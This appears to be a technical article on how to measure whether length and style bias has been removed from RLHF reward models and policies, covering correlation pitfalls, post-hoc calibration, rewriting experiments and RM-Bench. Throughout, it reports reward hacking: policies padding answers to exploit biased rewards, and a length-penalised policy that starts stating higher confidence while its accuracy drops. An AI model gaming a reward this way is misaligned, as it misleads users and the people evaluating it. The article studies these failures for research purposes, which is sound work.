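# Measuring whether length and style debiasing succeeded

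## What it means for length and style bias to be removed

Developers train chat models partly on judgments about which of two responses is better. The judges, whether people or other language models, tend to favor long answers and answers with bold text and lists. A model trained on their choices learns to write this way even when a short, plain answer would be better. A score has length bias if it rises with length by more than the added length improves the answer, and style bias if it does the same with formatting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how trained models exploit flawed scoring, ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common kind.

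Many methods are said to remove length and style biases, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) surveyed 30 published works on removing biases of this sort and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed them. Part of the problem is that "removed" can mean several things. To tell which meaning matters, we need to know how a judge's preferences come to affect a model's writing.

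### From comparisons to a reward

The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a prompt, two responses and a judge who picks one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the standard training rule from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference in scores, r(A) − r(B), into a probability:

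P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

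If longer responses win more often, the reward model can predict the judges' choices better by adding some score for length, whether or not length is why those responses won. Longer responses do win more often. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. The gap was wider in data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 was the judge, with averages of 325 and 239 words.

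A small amount of data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues deleted every example with the formatting they were studying from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two versions of a response differed only in list formatting, this model chose the list 51% of the time. After they mixed in pairs in which the list version always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

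### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The simplest way to apply a reward to it is best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes what the user reads without changing the policy's weights. If one response in ten is padded and the reward model always scores padded responses above the rest, best-of-16 returns a padded response 81% of the time.

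Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can push the policy into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood when this stage began. The quantity to maximise is

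average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how strongly drifting from the reference policy is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the known exact solution to this problem. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

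Because of that exponential, a small bias in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but one is padded and gets a reward 0.2 higher, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 55–45 preference for the padded one. A test of the reward model could easily miss a preference that small. Yet with β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their direct preference optimization runs, the optimal policy writes the padded response about 7.4 times as often as the other. Real training runs move toward this optimum but don't reach it.

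Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around: if the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off the policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals

β × log(policy's probability of the response / reference policy's probability of it)

The prompt term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the judges' choices. This leaves no standalone reward model to inspect, although researchers can still compute the implicit reward above. The policy learns any length pattern in the comparisons directly.

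### When length deserves its reward

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the problem, scored 4,000 model outputs with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length. The paper treated this as contrary to what people want, since length alone should not settle how helpful an answer is. But longer answers are sometimes better, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the scores depart from what people want.

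A proof that handles every case is longer than one that skips a case, and it is better because it is complete. A reward model that scored the two equally would show no association with length on this pair, but its scores would be wrong. If someone asks whether a whale is a mammal, however, four paragraphs on marine biology add nothing to "yes", and any reward for their length is bias. The value of formatting also depends on the request. Numbered steps help someone assembling a bookcase but would be out of place in a letter of condolence.

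Lamparth and colleagues define a feature of a response as spurious if it carries no further information about true quality once the prompt and the response's other features are known. Length fits this definition badly because it reflects both comprehensiveness and padding, and such a mixed feature usually counts as relevant under their definition. They accept this and note that anyone who sets out to debias a feature has already declared it spurious. That's a fair description of practice, but the declaration can be mistaken, and if it is, a method that removes the whole effect of length will also remove some of what made answers good.

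Researchers disagree about how an unbiased reward model should behave. Zhang and colleagues held that when two responses are identical except for one format pattern, the model should choose each about 50% of the time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) argued instead that a model should choose a response that exaggerates a feature about as often as people do. To measure how often people chose such responses, they had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

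Whether list bias or length bias looks worse depends on the target. The models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time, so list bias looks much worse against a 50% target. Length bias looks worse when the target is human preference. People also liked lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority least about them, on roughly 15% of pairs, and more often about length.

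The human rate seems the better target, but its value depends on how well the raters judged. Lambert points out that long answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to users who evaluate them quickly. Calibrating to hurried raters would therefore preserve their bias.

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models score a correct solution to a grade-school maths problem above an incorrect one, both when the correct solution is concise and when it is verbose. A language model wrote the verbose versions by expanding each solution to two to three times its length or more while keeping the same answer. One recent reward model from AllenAI scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. Correcting that model's bias means raising its reward for long answers.

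### What success requires

A debiasing method succeeds when the spurious feature no longer raises the reward, the policy's true quality improves, and no other spurious feature replaces it.

The reward is the easiest part to check, but the same maths test shows that removing its sensitivity to length is not enough. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose, a gap of 34 points. After correction the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%. The correction worked by any measure of sensitivity to length, but it left the model less accurate than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the AllenAI model, the same correction raised accuracy on verbose solutions from 56% to about 76% without lowering it on concise ones.

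Shorter output doesn't prove much either. Shen and colleagues illustrate their method with a request to use the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model gives a longer answer, and its sentence makes sense. Their debiased policy gives a shorter but ungrammatical answer, saying that fixing a leaking pipe "is a stitch in time saves nine". This is only one example, but they chose it to show the method working.

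Debiasing overcorrects when it lowers true quality. Typically, the length penalty is so heavy or indiscriminate that the policy drops steps and caveats the reader needed. A milder penalty would sometimes solve this, but in other cases it wouldn't, because the penalised length contained useful content.

In bias substitution, the targeted feature shrinks but the policy starts exploiting a different one. Lamparth and colleagues produced an example by training a small Llama model with a penalty on every token. Average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, so tracking length alone would have suggested success. But the policy also began to state higher confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

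A policy can improve overall while some other spurious feature shifts, and the formal classification by Lamparth and colleagues covers this case. It counts any change in such a feature, up or down, which is stricter than requiring only that no such feature increase. Some changes are also a mechanical result of length, since a shorter answer has less room for exclamation marks.

Nobody can observe the true quality of a response directly, so researchers estimate it from human votes, a judge model's verdicts, or accuracy on questions with known answers. Votes and verdicts can carry the same bias researchers are trying to measure, since a judge may respond to how much information an answer contains as well as to how desirable it otherwise is. Accuracy avoids this problem but covers only part of what people want from a response.

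### The kinds of evidence, and how to game them

Researchers examine the reward model in two main ways, usually on responses chosen in advance:

- Reward–length correlation measures how closely the scores follow length across a set of responses.
- Editing experiments lengthen, shorten or reformat a response while keeping its content as steady as possible, and record how the score moves.

They examine the policy, through what it writes, in four:

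- Length-controlled win rates estimate, by regression, how often a judge model would prefer the policy's answers if they were as long as a baseline's.
- Style control adds differences in length and formatting to the regression that turns human votes into a ranking of models.
- Length-matched pairs give human judges two responses of nearly equal length, so that length can hardly decide the comparison.
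- Length drift is the change in the policy's average response length over the course of training.

Tests of the reward model provide evidence about whether it still rewards length or style. Win rates, votes and human judgments provide evidence about quality, and length drift shows only how the policy's response length changed. None of the six methods tests for a new spurious feature unless someone decides to measure that feature.

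All of these measures can be gamed, meaning that the score can improve without achieving what it stands for, whether someone intends this or it happens as a by-product of optimization. The idea comes from work on reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) was the first paper to define reward hacking formally, as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. A stand-in is safe if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper also shows that, when every possible randomised policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

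*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimization that leaves a policy with lower true reward than the policy it is compared against. In one of its examples, a traffic controller rewarded for average speed has self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars on the ramps don't move. Gaming, as used here, is broader and includes any case where the score improves but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

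Lambert describes a series of papers from 2023 and 2024 that, through both ambition and accident, reported small models beating far larger ones on benchmarks like AlpacaEval. Hardly anyone went on to use these models. Long answers were so common among them that AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, added corrections for length.

A measure of debiasing can be misleading even when nobody intends it to be. One family of methods estimates how much a reward model's score depends on length over a set of responses, then subtracts that amount. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if a researcher then checks for the same dependence on the same responses, the result is zero by construction. The dependence can return when the policy writes different responses.

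## Correlation between reward and length on fixed responses

The easiest way to look for length bias is to score existing responses and check whether the scores rise with length. This doesn't require training a policy or judging answers. Several debiasing papers report the result as a correlation coefficient before and after their correction.

Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of reward and length by the product of their standard deviations:

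correlation = cov(reward, length) / (sd(reward) × sd(length))

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only if all the points lie on a straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever a longer response always scores higher, even if reward doesn't rise at a constant rate with length. Some papers instead report R², the share of the variation in reward explained by a straight-line fit on length. When length is the only predictor, R² is the square of Pearson's correlation.

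None of these figures gives the size of the effect. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 tokens. The correlation is close to 1 if its scores hardly vary otherwise and close to 0 if they vary a lot with content, but the policy gains the same 0.2 points for another 100 tokens either way. A slope, in points per 100 tokens, would be more informative, although slopes are hard to compare between reward models that score on different scales.

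### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Most test sets contain many prompts, and the choice of whether to mix them can decide the result. Here are four responses to two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 2 |
| A | 200 | 1 |
| B | 300 | 2.5 |
| B | 400 | 1.5 |

The pooled correlation over all four responses is 0 by either coefficient. The within-prompt correlation, computed for each prompt and then averaged, is −1. This reward model always scores the shorter of the two answers to a prompt higher, but a pooled test would detect no length bias.

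The pooled covariance is the sum of the average covariance within a prompt and the covariance between the prompts' average lengths and average rewards. Here the first is −25. The second is +25 because prompt B's answers are longer and score higher on average, so the pooled covariance is zero.

Only the correlation within each prompt matters for training or selection, because best-of-N and the Bradley-Terry formula both compare answers to the same prompt. A constant added to every score for one prompt cancels out in these comparisons, but it still changes the pooled correlation. Adding 10 points to both of prompt B's scores moves the pooled correlation from 0 to 0.85, while the within-prompt correlation stays at −1. Lamparth and colleagues note the same problem in their own measure of how much a reward depends on a feature. A shift that depends only on the prompt changes their measure but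 not the optimal policy, and they give a second version that such shifts don't affect.

Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ a lot in practice. *One Bias After Another* describes a test with 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, all written by a small Llama model and scored by five reward models. In absolute value, the pooled correlation averaged 0.32 across the reward models, and the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10. Much of the apparent length bias therefore came from differences between prompts. Prompts that call for long answers may also tend to get high scores. Whatever the reason, a policy can't exploit these differences, because it doesn't choose its prompts.

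Within-prompt correlation is informative only when each prompt has several responses. Many benchmarks have only two, so the correlation for each prompt is either 1 or −1 (unless the lengths or scores tie). The average is then just the share of prompts where the longer response scores higher minus the share where the shorter one does.

### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction that works on scores a reward model has already given, with no retraining. They assume that each score is the sum of two things, the quality of the response and a bias that depends only on its length. The procedure goes like this:

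1. Score a collection of responses and record the length of each in characters.
2. Estimate the typical reward at each length by local regression, which fits a straight line through the points near that length and gives the nearest points the most weight. Repeat the fit several times, giving less weight to points far from the curve.
3. Subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's reward.
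4. Compare responses by what is left.

Subtracting the fit removes the correlation as a matter of arithmetic. With a single straight line instead of a local regression, the fitted slope is b = cov(reward, length) / var(length). The covariance between length and what is left is then

cov(reward, length) − b × var(length) = 0

This holds for any set of responses and any reward model, even a useless one. Local regression gives a correlation near zero instead of exactly zero, but it can fit a curve.

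For their main test, Huang and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They fitted the curve to all 5,970 responses and measured the correlation on the same responses, so it was bound to fall. Its average absolute value dropped from 0.293 to 0.023.

The accuracy figures from the same test are better evidence, because the regression doesn't use the human preference labels. Calibration takes seconds to run, and across 33 reward models it raised the RewardBench score by 3.11 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9.

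The lower correlation did not necessarily cause the improvement. Huang and colleagues also tried a flat penalty of 0.001 points per character, which gained 2.18 points on average, about 70% of calibration's gain, while the average correlation only fell to 0.209. The average fell so little partly because a flat penalty overcorrects some reward models, so that they tend to score short answers higher, and the average ignores signs, so a correlation of −0.2 counts the same as one of +0.2. Even so, accuracy and correlation were only loosely related.

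Calibration also makes the strong assumption that the lengths of two responses are unrelated to which one is better. When that is false, subtracting the whole curve also removes some of the reward for quality. Huang and colleagues offer a constant for subtracting only part of the curve in such cases, but a developer can't set it properly without knowing how much of the slope is bias, which nobody knows.

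The other weakness is that the curve is fitted to responses to all prompts at once. For example, with the same four lengths as in the table above, a reward model whose scores don't depend on length within a prompt might give both answers to prompt A a score of 0.5 and both answers to prompt B a score of 3. The pooled correlation is 0.89, and a straight line through the four points rises by 1 point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line and adding back the average score of 1.75, to make the numbers easier to read, gives rewards of 2, 1, 2.5 and 1.5, the same as in the table. The pooled correlation has improved from 0.89 to 0, but the corrected rewards now favor the shorter answer to each prompt.

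Something similar happens with real reward models. When *One Bias After Another* re-tested calibration on held-out prompts, the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

### Curves that one number can't describe

A correlation coefficient measures how steadily reward rises or falls with length, so it can miss a reward that rises and then falls. If responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens score 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, the Pearson and Spearman coefficients are both 0, yet a policy that writes 100 tokens could triple its reward by writing 300.

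Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a lopsided version of this shape. They trained reward models on dialogue comparisons collected by Anthropic, then trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases declined gently.

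The correlation for such a reward model depends on which responses the tester picks. It would be high on short answers and around zero or slightly negative on long ones. A flat penalty per token would also fit badly, because it would be too small below 100 tokens and too large above.

Zhao and colleagues remove the bias during training. The reward model learns to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Training switches between the reward model and the small network every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up with the changing scores. They calculate the correlation over a training batch, which mixes prompts, so it is again a pooled correlation. Low correlation is part of the training target, so finding it afterwards doesn't prove much.

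### Accuracy split by length

A more useful check splits the test comparisons by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, and reports the reward model's accuracy on each group. A reward model that ranked purely by length would get 100% where people preferred the longer response and 0% where they preferred the shorter one. The longer response won 58% of the comparisons that Zhao and colleagues used, so this model would be 58% accurate overall, which could be mistaken for modest skill.

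*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports the same split on RewardBench for two reward models: FsfairX, built on Llama 3, and GRM, a smaller one built on Gemma. Shinoda and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration and their own method, which identifies neurons whose activity tracks length or one of four other surface features, such as bold text, and holds those neurons at their median values. The first two rows below come from Zhao and colleagues and the rest from Shinoda and colleagues.

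| Reward model | Correction | Accuracy, longer preferred (%) | Accuracy, shorter preferred (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9B | none | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | bias fitting | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| FsfairX | none | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 |
| FsfairX | calibration | 93.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| FsfairX | neurons held at median | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 |
| GRM | none | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
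| GRM | calibration | 90.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| GRM | neurons held at median | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

The uncorrected Gemma2-9B model did slightly worse than chance when the shorter response was better. Bias fitting cut the accuracy gap between these pairs and those where the longer response was better from 33 points to under 3. Overall accuracy changed by less than a point, so judging by that alone, the method would have seemed to do almost nothing.

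For FsfairX, calibration lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the first group and raised it by 8.0 on the second. Shinoda and colleagues call this a trade-off, and it is much steeper on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses. They present their own method as avoiding the trade-off, and on FsfairX it does, but mainly because it changes accuracy by only about 0.1 points on each group. They suggest this is because the tuning selected too few neurons in this model, under 0.1% compared with 1.7% in GRM.

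GRM started with almost no gap, and calibration introduced a small one of about 2 points in favour of long responses. This is a guess, but the most likely reason is that GRM's scores fell slightly with length across the pool, so removing that trend raised the scores of long responses throughout.

Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to label training data. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected answers. Uncorrected FsfairX scored the longer response higher in 63% of pairs, and calibrated FsfairX did so in 42%. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so these shares convert directly into within-prompt correlations of roughly +0.26 and −0.17. Calibration overcorrected here, which the pooled correlation would not have shown. Holding neurons at their median left the share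 at 63%, consistent with its small effect on accuracy.

A reward model can be equally accurate on both groups and still be biased, because the labels come from judges who may favour length, and one group may contain easier comparisons. Still, unlike a correlation, the separate accuracies show which kind of mistake a correction fixed and which kind it introduced.

### The same reward model on new responses

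*One Bias After Another*, for example, fits a correction to one kind of response and measures it on another. The correction, from the maths test described earlier, changes the reward model's internal activations. The researchers average the activations for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction representing verbosity. For any new response, they remove the activation's component along this direction before the model computes its score.

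They built the direction from grade-school maths alone and then measured pooled Spearman correlation on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark:

| Reward model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 |

The correlation fell sharply for the old DeBERTa model and rose for the AllenAI one. The paper treats the changes for the three Skywork models as statistically insignificant. If a lower correlation means less bias, the correction reduced bias in one of the five models and increased it in another.

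The paper interprets this differently. The four newer models had penalised verbose solutions in the maths test, so correcting them means rewarding length more, which should raise the correlation slightly. This is reasonable, but it means that a fall in the correlation counts as success for one model and a rise for another. We can tell which direction is an improvement only from the maths test, where the right answers are known.

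DeBERTa had by far the best-looking change in correlation, but on RewardBench 2 it picked the preferred response 26.4% of the time before the correction and 24.2% after. Most prompts in this benchmark have four responses, so guessing would do about as well. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, which is within the 5-point margin the paper allows.

It is also odd that the newer models penalise verbosity in maths while their scores rise with length on RewardBench 2, even before any correction. The pooled correlation could arise because better answers in that benchmark are longer, because prompts with long answers get higher scores, or because the models have an ordinary length bias outside maths.

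A within-prompt correlation can also miss a bias if the responses don't vary enough in length. On 64 sampled solutions to each maths question, the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation was only +0.03, although the model had clearly penalised the much longer rewrites in the earlier maths test. During training, a policy can move to lengths that were rare or absent in the test set.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reported an early case of this in DPO. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets of human comparisons. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected responses.

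On the comparisons used for training, the policy's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and adding a strong length penalty made the correlation negative. On responses that the policy wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68), so checking only the training data would have missed the problem in all of these models.

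Some of the contrast probably exists because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On text drawn from the policy, each token adds zero or more on average, so longer samples tend to get higher totals even if training never favoured length. The length-penalised policies also showed the correlation, although their answers stayed much closer to the original model's lengths. The doubling in length is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the correlation is.

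### How to get a low correlation without removing the bias

The easiest way to get a low correlation is to fit the length correction and test it on the same responses, and fitting a more flexible curve of reward against length makes it easier still. If every response had a different length and the curve passed through every point, subtracting it would leave every reward at exactly 0. The corrected reward would have no length bias, but it would also carry no information about quality. Testing on new prompts catches this extreme case, but even on new prompts, the correlation pooled across prompts can stay low while the correlation within prompts does not.

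Random scores also pass this test, since their expected correlation with length is 0, both pooled and within prompts. They pass the split-accuracy test too, with about 50% accuracy in each group. Scores that are only partly random are harder to spot. Adding random noise with three times the variance of the original scores doubles their standard deviation and so halves the correlation with length, but it doesn't change the bonus per token. Over a long training run the noise averages out, while the bonus remains. A drop in correlation is therefore weak evidence of debiasing unless accuracy has held up.

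Opposite length biases can cancel out in the overall correlation. A reward model might reward length too much in short answers and too little in long ones, or favour long answers to chat prompts and short answers to maths questions. Averaging within-prompt correlations over prompts doesn't prevent this. The AllenAI model's within-prompt correlations averaged −0.06 on AlpacaEval prompts and +0.03 on maths questions, so its average would be almost zero on a test set with two maths questions for every AlpacaEval prompt. These correlations are small, but larger ones can cancel in the same way, depending on the mix of prompts the tester chooses.

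## Experiments that edit a response's length or style

A correlation between reward and length depends on which responses are in the test set. If the longest answers are also the most careful, reward will rise with length even for a reward model that responds only to care. An editing experiment avoids this problem by changing the length or formatting of a response, keeping the content, and scoring both versions. If nothing else changed, the difference in reward is the causal effect of the edit.

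Formatting is fairly easy to edit cleanly, since deleting asterisks or bullet points doesn't change the words. Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs for each of six patterns by finding responses that contained the pattern and removing it. They then measured how often a judge or reward model chose the original, counting a tie as half. FsfairX, one of the reward models from the calibration tests, chose bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%, but emojis only 15%. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six patterns.

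They used the same test to find, as described earlier, that a small share of biased pairs can make a reward model prefer lists. They also tried smaller shares, and did the same for bold text.

| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version chosen (%) | List version chosen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The smallest dose, at most about 100 pairs, produced a clear preference for lists, while the preference for bold text only became strong at 0.7%. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, so the first two figures for bold text are too close to tell apart.

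### Rewriting twice

Length is harder to change on its own, because adding 100 words to an answer always changes something else too. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and it tends to tidy the text as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that a rewrite can change more than the intended property. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its reward, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each one start with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

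Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to length, it works like this:

1. Ask a language model to make a short answer longer, or a long one shorter, and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to reverse the change.
3. Subtract the reward of the shorter rewrite from the reward of the longer one, ignoring the original.
4. Average over many responses.

Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so the effects of its tidying should cancel out. In the film review example, the second rewrite started with a vowel again and scored −5.6, which gives an effect of zero. Across the whole experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero regardless of the number of typos, while the single-rewrite estimate got worse as typos increased.

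The correction matters a lot for length. The paper's appendix lists eight randomly chosen answers from a forum for simple explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. One is a sloppy, lower-case answer about the history of shooting games, which scored 0.117. Lengthening it raised the score to 0.155, but shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.038 with a single rewrite and 0.007 with the double rewrite. Averaged over all eight answers, the estimates are 0.019 and 0.002.

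Eight answers prove little, but in the full results, double rewriting also gave much smaller length effects across several reward models than the simpler method of comparing long responses with different, shorter ones. Reber and colleagues concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

I would not go quite that far, because the cancellation rests on two assumptions.

  

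The first assumption is that the rewriter's accidental changes are the same in both directions, which is plausible for typos but doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer adds claims and shortening it removes them. The second is that these changes affect the reward additively, without interacting with length. The rewriter can also make errors that averaging won't fix. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it.

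Even a perfect estimate would only measure the effect of whatever GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer answer, and some of that may be useful detail. That is why Bharadwaj and colleagues, who built their pairs by double rewriting, also collected human votes on them.

### RM-Bench

Another way to handle useful detail is to use pairs of responses in which the correct one is known. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising the stronger author. The exception is harmful requests, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the incorrect answers. For maths and code, the researchers sampled answers until they had one right and one wrong. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results.

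GPT-4o's answers were usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, which produces bold text and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. In the chat portion, correct answers averaged 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 when concise.

Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in the same three styles, which makes nine pairings. The correct answer is more elaborate in the three easy pairings, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three hard ones. The reward model should score the correct answer higher in all nine.

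The first four rows below come from Liu and colleagues, and the last three come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a newer family of reward models.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM, Llama 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
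| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, 40M version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The original Skywork-Reward had the highest average of the nearly 40 models in the 2024 test, yet it chose the wrong answer more than half the time on hard pairs, where the wrong answer was more elaborate. If style had made no difference, its scores on easy, normal and hard pairs would all have been near 74.7. Style raised the easy score by 14 points and lowered the hard score by 28. The gain offset half of the loss, and the remainder was averaged over all three scores, so the average was less than 5 points lower despite a 42-point gap between easy and hard pairs.

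Nemotron's average was almost the same, with a gap of 25 points between its scores on easy and hard pairs. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests it favoured the plainer answer. The gap between easy and hard scores is therefore a better measure of style bias than the average or the hard score alone.

By that measure the newer models are much better. The gap is about 10 points for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and 4 for the 40M version, though still 22 for the Qwen version. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tested judges and reward models for 12 biases, found the Llama version still highly susceptible to several.

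### Reward models that penalise length

The maths test in *One Bias After Another*, in which the newer reward models penalised verbose solutions, is also an editing experiment. A small Llama model attempted each grade-school problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model may score the padded solution below the concise one, but it should score each of them above the incorrect solution about equally often.

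None of the five reward models met this standard. DeBERTa had the traditional bias toward longer responses. Padding a correct solution made the four newer models more likely to score a wrong one higher.

The paper attributes the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That's reasonable, but three of the four newer models come from the same Skywork-Reward-V2 training process, so the evidence covers only two processes, and nobody retrained a model from either one without the curation. The test also uses a single rewrite. If the small Llama model made mistakes while expanding some solutions, part of the penalty was deserved.

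This result can be reconciled with RM-Bench, where Skywork-Reward-V2 still does better when the correct answer is the elaborate one. RM-Bench makes short answers by cutting full ones down, while the maths test makes long answers by padding complete ones. A reward that rises until an answer is complete and then falls would produce both results. Reber and colleagues similarly point out that adding a property to responses that lack it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from responses that have it. A single figure for "the effect of length" can hide this difference, and a debiasing method that always corrects in the same direction would improve the scoring of either incomplete or padded answers and worsen the scoring of the other.

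### Biases at constant length

The experiments so far test biases that researchers already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for unsuspected biases in the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, using only the model's scores.

A language model read sampled responses and their rewards, then proposed features that might be raising the reward. For each feature, other language models rewrote responses once to include it and once to leave it out, with instructions to keep length and content about the same. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model scored the version with it higher on average but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and tested again.

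The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. These 10 are unlikely to be flukes, given the three rewriters from different companies and the strict significance threshold. But all 17 had already passed several rounds of filtering, so 10 in 17 is not the rate at which arbitrary features turn out to be biases.

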